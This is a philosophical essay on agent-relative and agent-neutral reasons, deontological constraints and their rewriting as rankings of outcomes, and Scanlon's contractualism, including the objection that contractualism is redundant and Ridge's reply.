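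By 1998, McNaughton and Rawling no longer thought that agent-relativity separated deontology from consequentialism. A rule consequentialist holds that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Those rules may well forbid killing and tell parents to look after their own children, so she accepts agent-relative reasons too. Unlike a deontologist, she justifies these reasons by their contribution to the impersonal good.

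### Relativity to time, and Dreier's recipe

A reference to the agent is not always enough to state a constraint. In an example of Hammerton's, Sita has made comparable promises to three colleagues. Her promise to Chang is due today, and her promises to Ash and Bart are due tomorrow. If she keeps the first, she won't be able to keep the other two. A rule that tells each person to minimise her own promise-breaking is agent-relative, but it tells Sita to break today's promise. A rule that forbids this has to mention the time as well:

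- ∀p ∀t (p must at time t act such that [p does not break a promise at t])

Hammerton calls this rule *moment-relative* as well as agent-relative, since it gives Sita a special concern with what she does now. Dougherty (2011) notes in *Agent-neutral deontology* that the same applies to killing. If a constraint forbids someone from killing even to prevent killings that she herself would commit at other times, it must be relative to times as well as to agents.

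Hammerton sees strong grounds for relaxing constraints this strict to allow a trade-off when one person would benefit from it. If Sita had made all three promises to Chang, it would seem reasonable for her to break one to keep the other two.

With both kinds of relativity available, we can turn a constraint into an instruction to bring about the best outcome. The method goes back to Dreier's *Structures of normative theories* (1993). As *Going Algorithmic* explains, we take whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant and build them into the act's consequences. If Maria kills someone, then part of the outcome is that she has killed someone. We rank outcomes from her standpoint at this moment, and place her killing one person now below others killing five. If she brings about the highest-ranked outcome, she will refuse to kill. Each gunman has a different ranking, in which his own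 killing comes near the bottom. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* applies the method to an absolute ban on lying, which becomes, roughly, the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

Dreier suggested that we could rewrite any plausible moral theory in this way, though philosophers still dispute whether the method works for all of them. He concluded that whether a theory is neutral or agent-centred matters more than whether it is consequentialist. In *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021), Portmore argues that an agent-relative consequentialism accounts for constraints better than the usual deontological theories do.

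The method shows only that some ranking of outcomes matches each set of verdicts, not that all reasons are reasons to promote something. We put Maria's killing below the five others because we already thought that she should not kill, so the ranking doesn't explain why she shouldn't. If we assume that a reason must correspond to such a ranking, then the reason against killing is agent-relative, because no single ranking of this kind would match the verdicts about both Maria and the gunmen. Without that assumption, we can't classify the constraint just by rewriting it as a ranking.

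Even the claim that consequentialists need a separate ranking for each person is in dispute. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022) defends a consequentialism that is agent-neutral but includes constraints, on the grounds that people assess states of affairs in first-personal terms.

### Korsgaard's charge and essentially shared reasons

Korsgaard traces the problem to Nagel's original formula, on which every reason is a reason to promote some event. In a remark that Ridge quotes, she warns that Nagel may arrive at consequentialism only "because that is where he started". Nagel thought his wording was harmless, since he treated doing an act as a limiting case of promoting it. He also used "promote" broadly, so that an act promotes an outcome if the outcome would not happen without it, even if the act is not enough to bring the outcome about.

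If the reason against assault is neutral, then on Nagel's formula everybody has a reason to promote people's refraining from assault, whoever those people are. This includes Maria, who could get five people to refrain by committing one assault herself. The formula can't describe a neutral reason not to commit assaults that isn't also a reason to prevent assaults.

A reason is *essentially shared* if, whenever it is a reason for one person to do something, it is equally a reason for anyone else to promote that person's doing it. In Ridge's example, if my reason to take a walk is essentially shared, everyone has just as much reason to promote my taking the walk. In the ordinary sense of "shared", two people share a reason to take a walk if each would find it pleasant, even if neither has any reason to help the other take one.

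If all reasons were *teleological*, that is, reasons to promote some state of affairs, neutral reasons would normally be essentially shared. Suppose Omar has a reason to donate because his donation would help a village get clean water. Persuading him to donate would also help the village get clean water, so anyone who could persuade him has the same reason to do so. The only complication is holism, which allows that something about that person's situation might defeat the reason in their case.

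The reason against assault is different because it doesn't mention any state of affairs that refraining would promote. Each person can have a reason not to commit assaults without anyone having a reason to prevent other people's. Ruling this out would require showing that all reasons are teleological. Ridge regards that claim as a substantive doctrine that people can reasonably reject, and Scanlon has argued at length that it is false.

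Ridge thinks that philosophers often confuse neutral reasons with essentially shared ones. He finds this confusion in Dreier, in McNaughton and Rawling, and even in Korsgaard, whose phrase "common property" for neutral reasons suggests that they are shared.

A reason to promote an outcome can also be neutral in form without giving everyone that goal. *Agent-Neutral Reasons* (1997) challenges the assumption that a reason to promote the general happiness must be a reason for everybody. Theories usually limit the scope of a reason to the people whose own interests or projects it concerns, but they could coherently limit it in other ways. For instance, a theory might hold that only adults have a reason to promote the general happiness. That reason would not refer to the adults' own interests, but it would not be a reason for everyone.

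### Dougherty's shared constraint

Dougherty wants to show that a constraint can be a goal that everyone shares. Suppose that Ben is watching Maria decide. Dougherty thinks a deontologist can attractively say that Ben should want her not to kill, and should stop her if he can, even though the gunmen will then kill five people. On this view, she and Ben both oppose what Hammerton calls *preventative killings*, which are killings done to prevent more killings by others. So Dougherty proposes that everyone should ensure that no one commits a preventative killing. In McNaughton and Rawling's notation, the rule is:

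- ∀p (p should ensure that [nobody kills to prevent more killings by others])

There is no p in the brackets, so the rule is neutral by their own test. Any constraint stated as a rule about what each person must not do has a counterpart like this.

Dougherty mentions two attractions of such a theory. Everyone would have the same goals and preferences about what people do, which he describes as sharing a moral vision. It would also answer the complaint that constraints require people to keep their own hands clean at the expense of other people's lives, since Ben opposes the killing as much as Maria does. Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* defends his approach. Bruns (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, arguing that deontology no longer looks paradoxical if we see it as a neutral theory that gives priority to people's moral standing.

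Hammerton replies that Dougherty's rule depends on an ambiguity in the word "ensure". If "ensure" means "guarantee", nobody could obey the rule, since nobody can stop every preventative killing. If it means "promote", the rule is agent-neutral but not a constraint. He imagines that Tom and Mary are each about to commit a preventative killing, and that you can stop them both only by committing one yourself, perhaps because seeing it would horrify them into giving up their plans. In that case, promoting the goal of no preventative killings would require you to commit one.

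The remaining possibility is that "ensure" means "honour", a term Hammerton takes from Pettit. To honour a value is to exemplify it in everything one does, even if that means there will be less of it overall. The rule would then forbid you to kill, but it would be agent-relative, because it would give each person the aim that *she* exemplifies respect for the value.

This is a good objection to Dougherty's rule, but he also considers a way of ranking outcomes that avoids it. On this ranking, if one killing prevents two others, the outcome with the one killing is to that extent impersonally worse than the outcome with the two. If you kill to stop Tom and Mary, your killing prevents two others, so the outcome is to that extent worse than if you had refused. Everyone can use the same ranking, and someone who aims at the best outcome will refuse to kill.

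Dougherty doesn't believe the ranking is correct, and uses it only to show that a theory that tells everyone to promote the best outcome can agree with deontologists about such cases. The ranking has the strange implication that five murders are better than one if the one would have prevented them. Still, it shows that constraints and shared goals are compatible. Recognizing a reason not to kill doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether we should adopt such a goal.

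Hammerton also has a general argument that constraints cannot give everyone the same aim. A constraint against a type of act has to apply even when one such act would prevent several others. But if everyone has the aim that no innocent person is killed, they all succeed or fail together, so Maria can't fail at it to make the gunmen fail less. A rule with a common aim therefore never forbids the kind of trade that constraints are meant to forbid.

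The argument seems sound if everyone's aim stays the same over time, but Broome gives an example in which it changes. He describes a view on which all available resources should go to rescuing a miner whenever one is trapped, even if this leaves less money for safety measures and more miners die later as a result. Broome says that the view is neutral, because it requires all of us alike to contribute, though it may be relative to the moment.

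Hammerton tests the rule by supposing that if you lent a truck to the rescue, two jealous rivals would withdraw theirs. If you should lend yours anyway, the rule gives each person a separate aim. If you should hold back so that more trucks arrive, he says, the rule only requires people to promote the rescue and contains no constraint.

But his wording of the second version leaves out that the miner is trapped *now*. Suppose that abandoning today's miner would shock people into rescuing two others next month, whom they would otherwise abandon. A rule that always favours whoever is trapped at the time forbids this trade, and at any given moment it gives everyone the same aim. So a constraint can be neutral between people and relative to times. A similar rule could forbid Maria to kill now if the gunmen would not shoot until later. But it would forbid this because of when the killings happen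 rather than who commits them, and that is not why people usually think she should refuse.

### Acting in a certain way and bringing something about

Hammerton agrees that constraints are agent-relative, but he thinks McNaughton and Rawling were wrong to turn every rule into a rule about ensuring. Not killing someone is different from ensuring that you don't kill them. Suppose Lee shoots at the President but misses because the President happens to turn his head. Lee has not killed the President, but he has not ensured that he didn't kill him. Similarly, Hammerton did not kill Napoleon, who died in 1821, but he did not ensure that he didn't.

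The translation also fails for rules about minimising. The superhero Clark Kent prevents as many killings as he can, but sometimes two villains strike in different places and he can reach only one. He obeys the rule to minimise killings without ensuring that there are none.

Hammerton therefore uses different verbs for different rules:

- ∀p (p must act such that [p does not kill innocent people])
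- ∀p (p must bring it about, to the greatest degree that p can, that [there is minimal killing of innocent people])

In his sense, acting such that something is so means acting in ways consistent with its being so, given how the world is. Lee's shot was consistent with the President's survival, so Lee counts as obeying the first rule. Bringing something about to the greatest degree one can means promoting it. Hammerton still tests a rule by looking for a p in the brackets, so the first rule is agent-relative and the second is agent-neutral.

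The two verbs distinguish doing something from promoting it, which Nagel's formula did not. But the way Hammerton writes the first rule still affects its classification. "Act such that" needs a whole statement after it, and the subject of that statement has to be the person who is acting. "Each person must tell the truth" and "each person must give to charity" also come out relative if we translate them this way. Any rule about what to do will be relative unless the act is itself one of ensuring or promoting something, which lets us eliminate the second p. On this account, therefore, a rule is neutral only if it gives everyone a common goal.

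If we leave the rule as "each person must not kill", there are no brackets in which to look for a p. Schroeder similarly argued in 2011 that if what a person ought to do is an action rather than a state of affairs, all moral rules require the same thing of everybody, and the distinction collapses. In Maria's case, she and the gunmen are all required not to kill. Hammerton answers that an action can contain a statement, as "ensuring that nobody is killed" does, so we can still look for a p there. This works for an action like ensuring, but "not killing" contains a statement only if we choose to write it that way.

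Ridge therefore looks at the consideration that counts against the act, which is that it would be a killing, while Hammerton looks at what the rule requires people to make true of the world. We can't state that requirement without specifying who does the killing.

### Two senses of "agent-neutral"

Two other features of reasons are easy to mistake for neutrality, and Ridge gives counterexamples to both. One is universality, which means that if I judge that one person has a reason, I am committed to judging that anyone in relevantly similar circumstances has it too. The case of Jones and Smith showed that egoist reasons are universal in this sense but agent-relative.

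The other comes from Bernard Williams's distinction between *internal* and *external* reasons. A reason is internal if it counts as a reason because of its connection to the agent's desires, intentions and similar attitudes, and external if it doesn't. External reasons are not always agent-neutral. Suppose that people have reason to satisfy their own biological needs whether or not they care about them. This reason is external, but it is agent-relative because it refers to the agent's own needs.

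The dispute over assault suggests that "agent-neutral" has two senses:

- A reason is *neutral in form* if the consideration that favours or opposes the act makes no reference, apart from a trivial one, to the person who has the reason.
- A reason is *neutral as a goal* if it is a reason for everyone to promote some state of affairs.

The fact that an act would give someone pleasure is normally neutral both in form and as a goal, since anyone who can bring the pleasure about has a reason to do so. The facts that it would give *me* pleasure, that the child is my daughter, and that I promised are neutral in neither sense. The fact that an act would be a violent assault is neutral in form but not as a goal, unless we add something like Dougherty's shared aim.

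The two senses also affect how we classify whole theories. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McNaughton and Rawling describe two ways to define a neutral theory, as one that gives people only common aims or as one that accepts only neutral reasons. They think deontology is relative on either definition. But if reasons only have to be neutral in form to count as neutral, a theory that consists entirely of prohibitions on killing, assault and torture accepts only neutral reasons, even though it gives Maria and the gunmen different aims.

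## Scanlon's contractualism and its limit on grounds for rejecting principles

Scanlon agrees that killing, assault and promise-breaking are normally wrong, but he explains this by the fact that someone could reasonably object to any principle that permitted them, rather than by how bad their results are. He proposed the theory in a 1982 essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, and developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Scanlon had come to doubt by 1982 that the idea of well-being could serve the purpose consequentialists need it for. He still assessed principles by their effects on people's important interests, but he considered whether those effects gave individuals grounds for rejecting a principle, not the total value of the outcome.

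Under the book's formula, an act is wrong if, in the circumstances, it would break any set of principles for regulating people's behaviour which "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". The word "any" matters because several complete sets might be reasonable, as Adams (2001) points out in *Scanlon's Contractualism*. In that case an act is wrong only if all of them forbid it. Adams suggests that rejecting a set means refusing to accept it as a way of justifying what people do, so someone can live by one acceptable set without rejecting the others.

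In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he gave in New York in 2025, Scanlon says he somewhat regrets the theory's name, because on his view morality rests on people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles, not on a contract. Nobody has to make an agreement, and Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, explains why people's actual agreement would be a bad test. Some people think so little of their own interests that they don't object when others mistreat them, and that test would make the mistreatment right. But they could still reasonably reject a principle that permitted it.

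### Testing a principle

Suikkanen illustrates the test with an unnamed act that is mildly amusing to do, trivially harmful to the victim each time, and seriously harmful to anyone who suffers it repeatedly. Ringing strangers' doorbells and running away might be an example. The test then goes like this:

1. Take the rival principles. One permits people to ring doorbells for fun and the other forbids it.
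2. Suppose that people generally accepted each principle, and work out what positions they would occupy. Under the permissive principle, some people would do the ringing, and others, perhaps because they live near a school, would go to the door for nothing several times a day.
3. Find the reasons that each position gives for objecting. Residents have reason to object to the permissive principle because they would never get any peace. Pranksters have reason to object to the other one because they would lose a little fun.
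4. Compare the objections. The residents' objection is much stronger, so they can reasonably reject the permissive principle. The pranksters can't reasonably reject the one that forbids ringing, and ringing is therefore wrong.

A burden is therefore never enough by itself to make rejection reasonable. The burdens that the alternatives would place on other people also matter. Scanlon calls this kind of justification interactive and contrasts it with Gerald Gaus's theory. For Gaus, a moral rule only has to be one that each citizen has reason, by his own standards, to prefer to having no rule. A man who thought that certain poor people didn't deserve help could therefore veto a duty to help them. On Scanlon's theory, he would have to take account of their reasons for wanting help.

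"Reasonable" here describes what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of considerations, rather than what is fair-minded or decent. In the same sense, it is reasonable for her to believe what her evidence supports. The considerations in the test are the effects on people of living under the principles. Nobody may object to a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts, since the test is meant to determine which acts are wrong. But people can take other principles for granted. When we test a principle about helping the needy, for example, we can assume that people are entitled to some of their possessions, and test the principles behind those entitlements separately.

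### Why Scanlon tests principles and not single acts

Parfit imagines that White would gain many years of life from one of Grey's organs, and that Grey would lose only a few by giving it up. Most people think that Grey may keep the organ. But if we compare only the two people whom this operation would affect, which might seem simpler, White's objection to Grey's keeping the organ seems stronger than Grey's objection to giving it up.

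Scanlon replies that we should ask what it would be like to live under a principle that requires people to give up an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it. Everyone, including White, would have to be ready to give up their organs, and White could keep his new one only until someone else needed it more. This makes White's reason to demand the organ much weaker than it seemed. Scanlon thinks it is too weak for White to reasonably reject a principle that lets Grey keep the organ, though he allows that people may dispute this.

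The example shows that people have reason to care about more than the effects of single acts. They also want what Scanlon, following John Stuart Mill, calls security. For instance, people want nobody else to read their letters, and they also want to be confident that nobody will. They can have that confidence only if others accept a principle against it.

Effects can also add up over a person's life. A tiny amount of pollution does nobody noticeable harm, but the pollution from millions of people may ruin someone's health. A duty to rescue places little burden on a passer-by who pulls one child out of a pond, but it could become very burdensome for someone who walked every day past a pond where children play unsupervised. Scanlon now thinks he oversimplified the pollution case. If there is an established rule against polluting, he thinks the polluter's act is wrong because it breaks that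 rule. If there is no such rule, he thinks part of the polluter's fault is doing nothing to help establish one.

Everson (2007), in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, quotes Scanlon's description of these principles as "general conclusions about the status of various kinds of reasons for action", so they are not simple commands like "Don't steal". The fourth test reason, that I promised, is an example. It would be reasonable to reject a principle on which promises never bind anybody when a third party would gain more from breaking them, because promises would then be worthless. It would also be reasonable for someone in desperate need to reject a principle that allowed no exceptions. This leaves a principle on which a promise normally gives a conclusive reason to keep it, but may not do so if breaking it is the only way to help someone in serious need. Scanlon doesn't think we can say in advance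 how serious the need must be. Like a default principle, this one leaves its exceptions open, but contractualism also offers a way of deciding on them, by comparing people's reasons for and against allowing each one.

### Generic reasons

Because a principle applies to many people we will never meet, we can't test it by asking about each person's tastes. Scanlon instead uses *generic* reasons, which anyone in a certain position would have. We identify them from general knowledge about what people in that position have reason to want, such as avoiding injury, being able to rely on what others tell them, and controlling what happens to their own bodies.

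A stoic who doesn't mind electric shocks is still in a position that gives people a strong reason to object to them. A man who would rather lose a hand than answer a false ring at the door doesn't have a stronger objection to one than his neighbours do. Judging objections by people's positions makes principles easier to use, since people don't have to investigate everyone's preferences before acting. It also makes the test depend on what people have reason to want, even if some irrationally want something else.

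### The two restrictions

Scanlon places two limits on the reasons that can count as grounds for rejecting a principle. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit calls them the *individualist restriction* and the *impersonalist restriction*.

The individualist restriction is that a ground for rejecting a principle must be a single person's own reason, so people can't add their objections together. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station, and the only way to free him sooner is to interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Each viewer has a small objection to a principle that requires the interruption. These objections might add up to a great deal, but no viewer suffers the total, so nobody can use it as an objection. The restriction applies only to adding across people, so the resident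 near the school can add up all the false rings at her own door.

The impersonalist restriction is that nobody can reject a principle by appealing to the impersonal goodness or badness of outcomes, or to the value of something apart from its effect on the person who objects. Scanlon accepts that there are such values. He thinks we have reason to prevent the pain of animals and that ignoring it is a moral fault, but he does not count this reason as a ground for rejecting a principle.

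The two restrictions exclude different things. One person can object on her own that a principle would let people flood a magnificent canyon, so this reason satisfies the individualist restriction, but it appeals to the canyon's value and not to any effect on her. The viewers' reasons are all about effects on the viewers themselves, and only adding those reasons together is illegitimate. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon gives up his earlier rule that we must compare objections strictly one against one, because it gives the wrong results when a rescuer can save more people or fewer. But he still requires any ground for rejection to be a single individual's personal reason.

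Personal reasons need not be about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes a lawn that will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. Suppose a principle lets only members of a privileged racial minority walk on the grass. Someone outside the minority can reject this principle even if her preferred alternative is that nobody walks on it. She couldn't walk on the grass in either case, but her objection is about her own status, because the principle treats her race as a reason for giving her less.

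Such cases raise the question of what makes a reason personal, if not a connection with the person's welfare. *What We Owe to Each Other* refers to the claims and status of individuals in certain positions. *Contractualism, Personal Values, and Well-Being* (2014) objects that this doesn't explain how a claim on one's own behalf differs from a claim on behalf of the Grand Canyon. The paper proposes that personal reasons are reasons for someone to prefer *her own situation* if something happens, and impersonal reasons are reasons to prefer *the world* if it happens. This gives the right result for the lawn, since being subject to a racist rule makes a person's own situation worse even if she never wanted to walk on the grass.

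### Why justification has to be to each person

The restrictions would be arbitrary if their only purpose were to avoid utilitarian conclusions. Scanlon defends them through the two questions that he thinks a moral theory must answer. The *question of content* is what makes acts right or wrong. The *question of acceptance* is why we should treat moral standards as normally decisive, both when we choose what to do and when we decide what we can demand of others.

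Even a complete and consistent list of wrong acts would leave open why we should accept its standards, since they might be only what our society has taught us. Scanlon thinks that Elizabeth Anscombe had this problem in mind when she argued that the idea of a moral law makes little sense without a divine lawgiver. Jeremy Bentham thought that utilitarianism solved it. Suikkanen describes how hard it is to find a good answer. Saying that people should avoid wrong acts because they are wrong explains nothing, and saying that other people will otherwise shun them gives the wrong kind of reason.

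Scanlon holds that we have good reason to want to live with others on terms that we can justify to each of them. If someone complains about what we did, we can then tell him that the principle we followed took his reasons as seriously as anyone else's. The individualist restriction serves this aim by allowing people to reject a principle only because of what it would mean for single individuals, not for a group taken together. If we leave Jones in the transmitter room and he complains, we could point to the viewers' total enjoyment, but no single viewer would have had to bear anything like what he is bearing if we had rescued him.

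Scanlon acknowledges Nicholas Southwood's objection that this answer isn't fundamental enough, but replies that he doesn't see how to go deeper. The answer depends on a judgement about which way of living with others is better, and a utilitarian could judge differently. Scanlon notes that Mill might have meant that everyone has strong reason to care about the general happiness, and so to want to live by principles that increase it. He replies that maximising happiness, however unequally people share it, is not obviously a better way of living in unity with others than following principles that we can justify to each of them. This is plausible, but Mill's followers needn't accept it.

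The argument also supports the individualist restriction better than the impersonalist one. If a woman says we shouldn't flood a canyon because it is magnificent, she is one person offering an intelligible reason, and taking her seriously would seem to include answering it. Scanlon needs a further claim to exclude her reason. He said in 1998 that his formula describes the kinds of concern we owe to other individuals, and that impersonal reasons by definition don't represent such concern. Parfit thinks this reply fails on the best version of the theory, and that Scanlon should give up both restrictions.

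### Whether the grounds for rejection are agent-relative

Suppose that a certain principle would leave me in agony. My reason for rejecting it is agent-relative on Nagel's account. If we treat rejecting a principle as something a person can do, and let K stand for a principle, the general claim behind my reason is:

- ∀p ∀K (living under K would leave p in agony → p has reason to reject K)

The p to the left of the arrow makes the reason relative. Ridge's default principles give the same result, because the reference to p's agony isn't trivial.

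Personal reasons for rejecting a principle are still agent-relative when they are generic. A generic reason leaves out a person's name, tastes and history, but it is still a reason for anyone in a certain position to object to what would happen to *her*. Egoist reasons also have the same form for everyone, and Korsgaard still counts them as relative. Everybody might have a personal reason to reject a principle that permits torture, since anyone could become a victim, but each would be objecting on her own behalf.

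If we drop the variable, we get a different theory. Consider this version:

- ∀p ∀K (living under K would leave someone in agony → p has reason to reject K)

This reason is agent-neutral, and it would let a bystander in no danger reject a principle because of the victim's agony, which Scanlon doesn't allow. The bystander has a reason to relieve the victim's pain, but that reason is not a ground for rejecting the principle. Suikkanen notes that she could object to her own distress, which would be a personal reason, though usually weaker than the victim's. The same agony can therefore give the victim an agent-relative reason to reject the principle and everyone an agent-neutral reason to help.

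Generic reasons cause more trouble for Pettit's account. "It would leave me in agony" contains the pronoun that makes a reason relative. But when we set out the test, we naturally say "it would leave the person in the victim's position in agony", which contains no pronoun. If that is a full statement of the reason, the reason is neutral. This is Ridge's objection about names, with the description of a position in place of a name, and the answer that worked for Nagel works here too. We need the pronoun, or a variable, to say that the reason belongs to the person in that position and not to everyone who can describe it.

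The objective-standpoint account does worst. Anyone who applies Scanlon's test has to step back from her own life and recognise the reasons that people in every position have. If a reason is neutral whenever we can recognise it from such a standpoint, all the grounds for rejection in contractualism are neutral, and the account misses the feature that distinguishes them. In *Saving Scanlon*, Ridge (2001) holds that these grounds must be agent-relative, and he uses this to defend Scanlon against the charge that the theory is redundant.

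### How the value of a canyon can still matter

But Scanlon has always given impersonal values an indirect role in the test. Someone can reject a principle because it would prevent her from responding to something she has good reason to value. This ground is personal because it is an effect on her, but it is a good ground partly because the thing really is worth valuing.

Suppose a power company wants to flood a canyon of great natural beauty. We can compare a principle that lets owners destroy such places whenever it is profitable with one that forbids this unless people urgently need what they would gain. Some objections to the permissive principle are straightforward, such as that the guides who work there would lose their living. Inés has a different kind of objection. She studies the canyon, looks after its paths and wants her children to know it. She does this because she thinks such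 a place deserves it, not for money or mainly for pleasure. Under the permissive principle, she couldn't count on being able to continue.

Inés can't reject the principle by saying only that the canyon is magnificent, but she can say that living under the principle would stop her from caring for something magnificent. This objection depends on the canyon's value, whereas a mere complaint about disappointment would not. She might be just as upset to lose a gravel pit she was equally attached to, but generic reasons don't depend on what a particular person happens to love. Her objection has force only if people in her position have good reason to care about the place, and they have that reason because of what the canyon is like. The rule that reasons must be generic therefore makes the canyon's value matter.

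Whether Inés's objection succeeds depends on how strongly others could object to forbidding the flooding. If the company would lose only some profit, she can probably reject the principle that permits the flooding. If the reservoir would bring electricity to a region whose hospitals have none, the patients there would have a very strong objection to a principle that forbade the flooding, and hers might not be enough.

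Values can count in the same indirect way against principles that demand too much. If a principle required people to spend all their spare time and money on strangers' needs, nobody could look after a canyon or be much of a friend. Scanlon thinks that because people have good reason to pursue such things, morality comes under pressure "to make room for these values". A parent could similarly object that a principle that never let her put her own child first would stop her from being a proper parent, which is a reason about her own life.

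One might object that this gets Inés's concern the wrong way round, since she wants to protect the canyon and not her own opportunities for protecting it. But her reason for looking after the canyon is still that it is magnificent. Scanlon needs to explain a different thing, which is why she has a complaint against the people who would flood it, and it is natural for that explanation to mention what they would be doing to her.

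But the indirect route doesn't cover every case. Suppose nobody visits a canyon or ever will, and the last person who knows about it blows it up for fun. This makes no difference to anyone's life, so no one can object to a principle that permits it.

### The limits of what we owe to each other

Scanlon accepts this result. In his book he says that we may well have reason, even moral reason, not to destroy such places, and that it would be natural to call destroying them wrong in a broad sense. But he thinks it would misrepresent this reason to say that we *owe* it to other people to preserve the places. His formula is only about *directed duties*, which are duties we owe to particular people. If we fail in such a duty, we wrong the person we owe it to.

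Scanlon didn't always limit his theory in this way, and in the 1982 essay he presented it as an account of morality. Scanlon (2025) recalls in *Morality and Responsibility* that by the time he wrote *What We Owe to Each Other*, he had come to see that people commonly count as moral faults some things his theory doesn't cover, such as neglecting to develop one's talents and failing to care about one's children. He called the part of morality it does cover "what we owe to each other". The Politika encyclopedia describes it as the part in which people make legitimate demands on their own behalf.

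Animals also fall outside Scanlon's contractualism. Only rational beings can have reasons to accept or reject moral standards, so Scanlon thinks that only they can live together on terms that each can justify to the others. But he also thinks that things can go well or badly for other animals, and that this gives us reasons that it is morally objectionable to ignore. He has no theory of this wider part of morality, although he doesn't think utilitarianism is the right one.

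Narrowing the theory protects it from some obvious counterexamples, such as cruelty to a dog or the destruction of an unvisited canyon. But Parfit suggested that the narrowing also makes the theory trivial, since Scanlon would then be claiming to explain only whatever part of morality his theory happens to fit. Everson similarly says that Scanlon can't just stipulate the boundary, which has to follow a real division within morality.

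Scanlon replies that we have different reasons to care about these kinds of fault, which he thinks shows that they belong to different subjects. This seems partly right, since someone who has wasted a talent may regret it bitterly without owing anyone an apology, while someone who breaks a promise must answer to a particular person. The boundary is less clear for the neglect of children, which he puts outside the theory. A neglected child seems to have as strong a complaint as the victim of a broken promise, so at least part of what is wrong with neglect must fall within the theory.

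## The objection that contractualism is redundant, and the reply from agent-relativity

Many critics think that contractualism explains nothing even within the part of morality that Scanlon meant it to cover. Suppose Carl wants to torture Ruth for fun. According to Scanlon, this would be wrong because anyone in Ruth's position could reasonably reject a principle that permitted it, on the ground that it would leave her in agony. The critics reply that her agony is enough by itself to make the act wrong. If they are right, we don't need to ask what Ruth could reject, and Scanlon's theory is redundant.

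### Versions of the objection

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised the objection in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She could not believe that torturing babies for fun is wrong because of what people would agree to. In her view, "it is the patent wrongfulness of the conduct that explains" why people would agree to forbid it. Scanlon's answer is that no one may reject a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts, so the reason against permitting the torture is the baby's needless suffering and death.

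But this answer raises the harder question of why the suffering doesn't make the torture wrong directly. Suikkanen's *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* (2005) lists seventeen philosophers who made objections of this kind after Scanlon's book came out. In a 1999 review that Suikkanen quotes, Simon Blackburn imagines that people could reject his principles because they lead to vast inequalities of wealth. He asks why the inequality isn't what is wrong with the principles: "Why go through the detour of dragging in the hypothetical agreement with others?" Colin McGinn says that causing infants and animals unnecessary pain is wrong because pain is bad, not because they could reasonably object.

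Other critics focus on motives. Scanlon was struck by how wrong it was not to help famine victims, and he thought utilitarianism could not explain this. These critics answer that he should be moved by the fact that people are starving, and that he needs no further reason to help.

In *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, Hieronymi points out that people who call the theory redundant may mean that it never changes what we have most reason to do, that "wrong" is only a label for other reasons, or that something other than reasonable rejection makes an act wrong. She also notes that pain can't fully explain why an act is wrong, since her dentist regularly causes her pain without wronging her. The critics therefore have to say what distinguishes the dentist from Carl. A consequentialist will point to further consequences, such as healthy teeth, while a contractualist will point to what patients and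 torture victims could each reasonably reject.

### Ridge's reply

In *Saving Scanlon*, Ridge admits that the objection might be sound if the grounds for rejecting a principle had to be agent-neutral. Suppose Ruth's ground were that torture adds to the suffering in the world. This is a reason for everyone to prevent torture, so Carl already has it. The contractualist test would then lead from a reason Carl has against the act to the conclusion that he has a reason against the act.

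Ridge's reply is that Scanlon's grounds for rejection must be agent-relative. His definition in 2001, which Suikkanen quotes, resembles Pettit's. A relative reason makes an "ineliminable (and non-trivial) pronominal back-reference" to the person who has it. Applied to Ruth's pain, the reply goes like this:

1. Ruth's ground for rejecting a principle that permits the torture is that it would leave *her* in agony.
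2. Carl doesn't have that reason, because he wouldn't be the one in agony. His own personal reason is that torturing her would amuse him, which counts in favour of doing it.
3. So the ground for rejection was not already Carl's reason to refrain, and we need an explanation of why Ruth's reason should matter to what he does.
4. Scanlon's explanation is that Carl has reason to act only in ways he can justify to other people, including Ruth. To justify the torture, he would need a principle that she couldn't reasonably reject. But her objection to permitting torture is far stronger than his objection to forbidding it, since he can have fun in other ways.
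5. The torture is therefore wrong, and its wrongness gives Carl a reason not to do it. It would give the same reason to anybody in his position.

So the test starts from reasons that belong to particular people and ends with a reason that applies to everyone. Ridge connects this with the familiar demand to imagine how it would feel if someone did that to you. To meet it, the wrongdoer has to attend to someone else's complaint.

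The reply also deals with Blackburn's example. Nobody can reject a principle merely because it leads to inequality. A poor man has to say what the inequality would do to him, for instance that he would be at the mercy of his employer or that others would treat him as an inferior. Suikkanen points out that this restriction affects which principles people can reject, so the theory has content of its own.

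Some personal objections still use moral words. Ruth might say that Carl's treatment of her would be cruel, and if "cruel" already implies "wrong", the theory is circular. Suikkanen answers that only the descriptive part of the word's meaning should count as her ground for objecting, which is that the act would cause her severe physical or psychological damage. Contractualism can then explain the moral part, which is that such damage is usually unjustifiable.

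### What wrongness is and what makes an act wrong

Philip Stratton-Lake's *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy* (2003) defends Scanlon differently, arguing that critics mistook his account of what moral wrongness is for an account of what makes particular acts wrong. A chess move is illegal if the rules forbid it, and a particular move may be illegal because it leaves the player's king in check. Neither fact makes the other redundant. Similarly, Ruth's agony can make the torture wrong, while its wrongness consists in the fact that people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it.

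Scanlon had said much the same in answer to Thomson. But Stratton-Lake thinks a revised objection survives, because Scanlon also holds that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason not to do it. Critics can still insist that the cruelty of torture is the only reason not to torture people, and that the possibility of rejecting a principle permitting it adds no second reason. Stratton-Lake proposes that Scanlon give up the claim that wrongness provides a reason.

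McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, argue that denying that wrongness provides a reason of its own doesn't help Scanlon avoid redundancy. If wrongness provides no such reason, calling an act wrong only reports that there are sufficient moral reasons against it. On their view, saying that there is sufficient reason not to reject principles forbidding torture is then a long-winded way of saying that there is sufficient reason not to torture, because "the reasons are the same in both cases".

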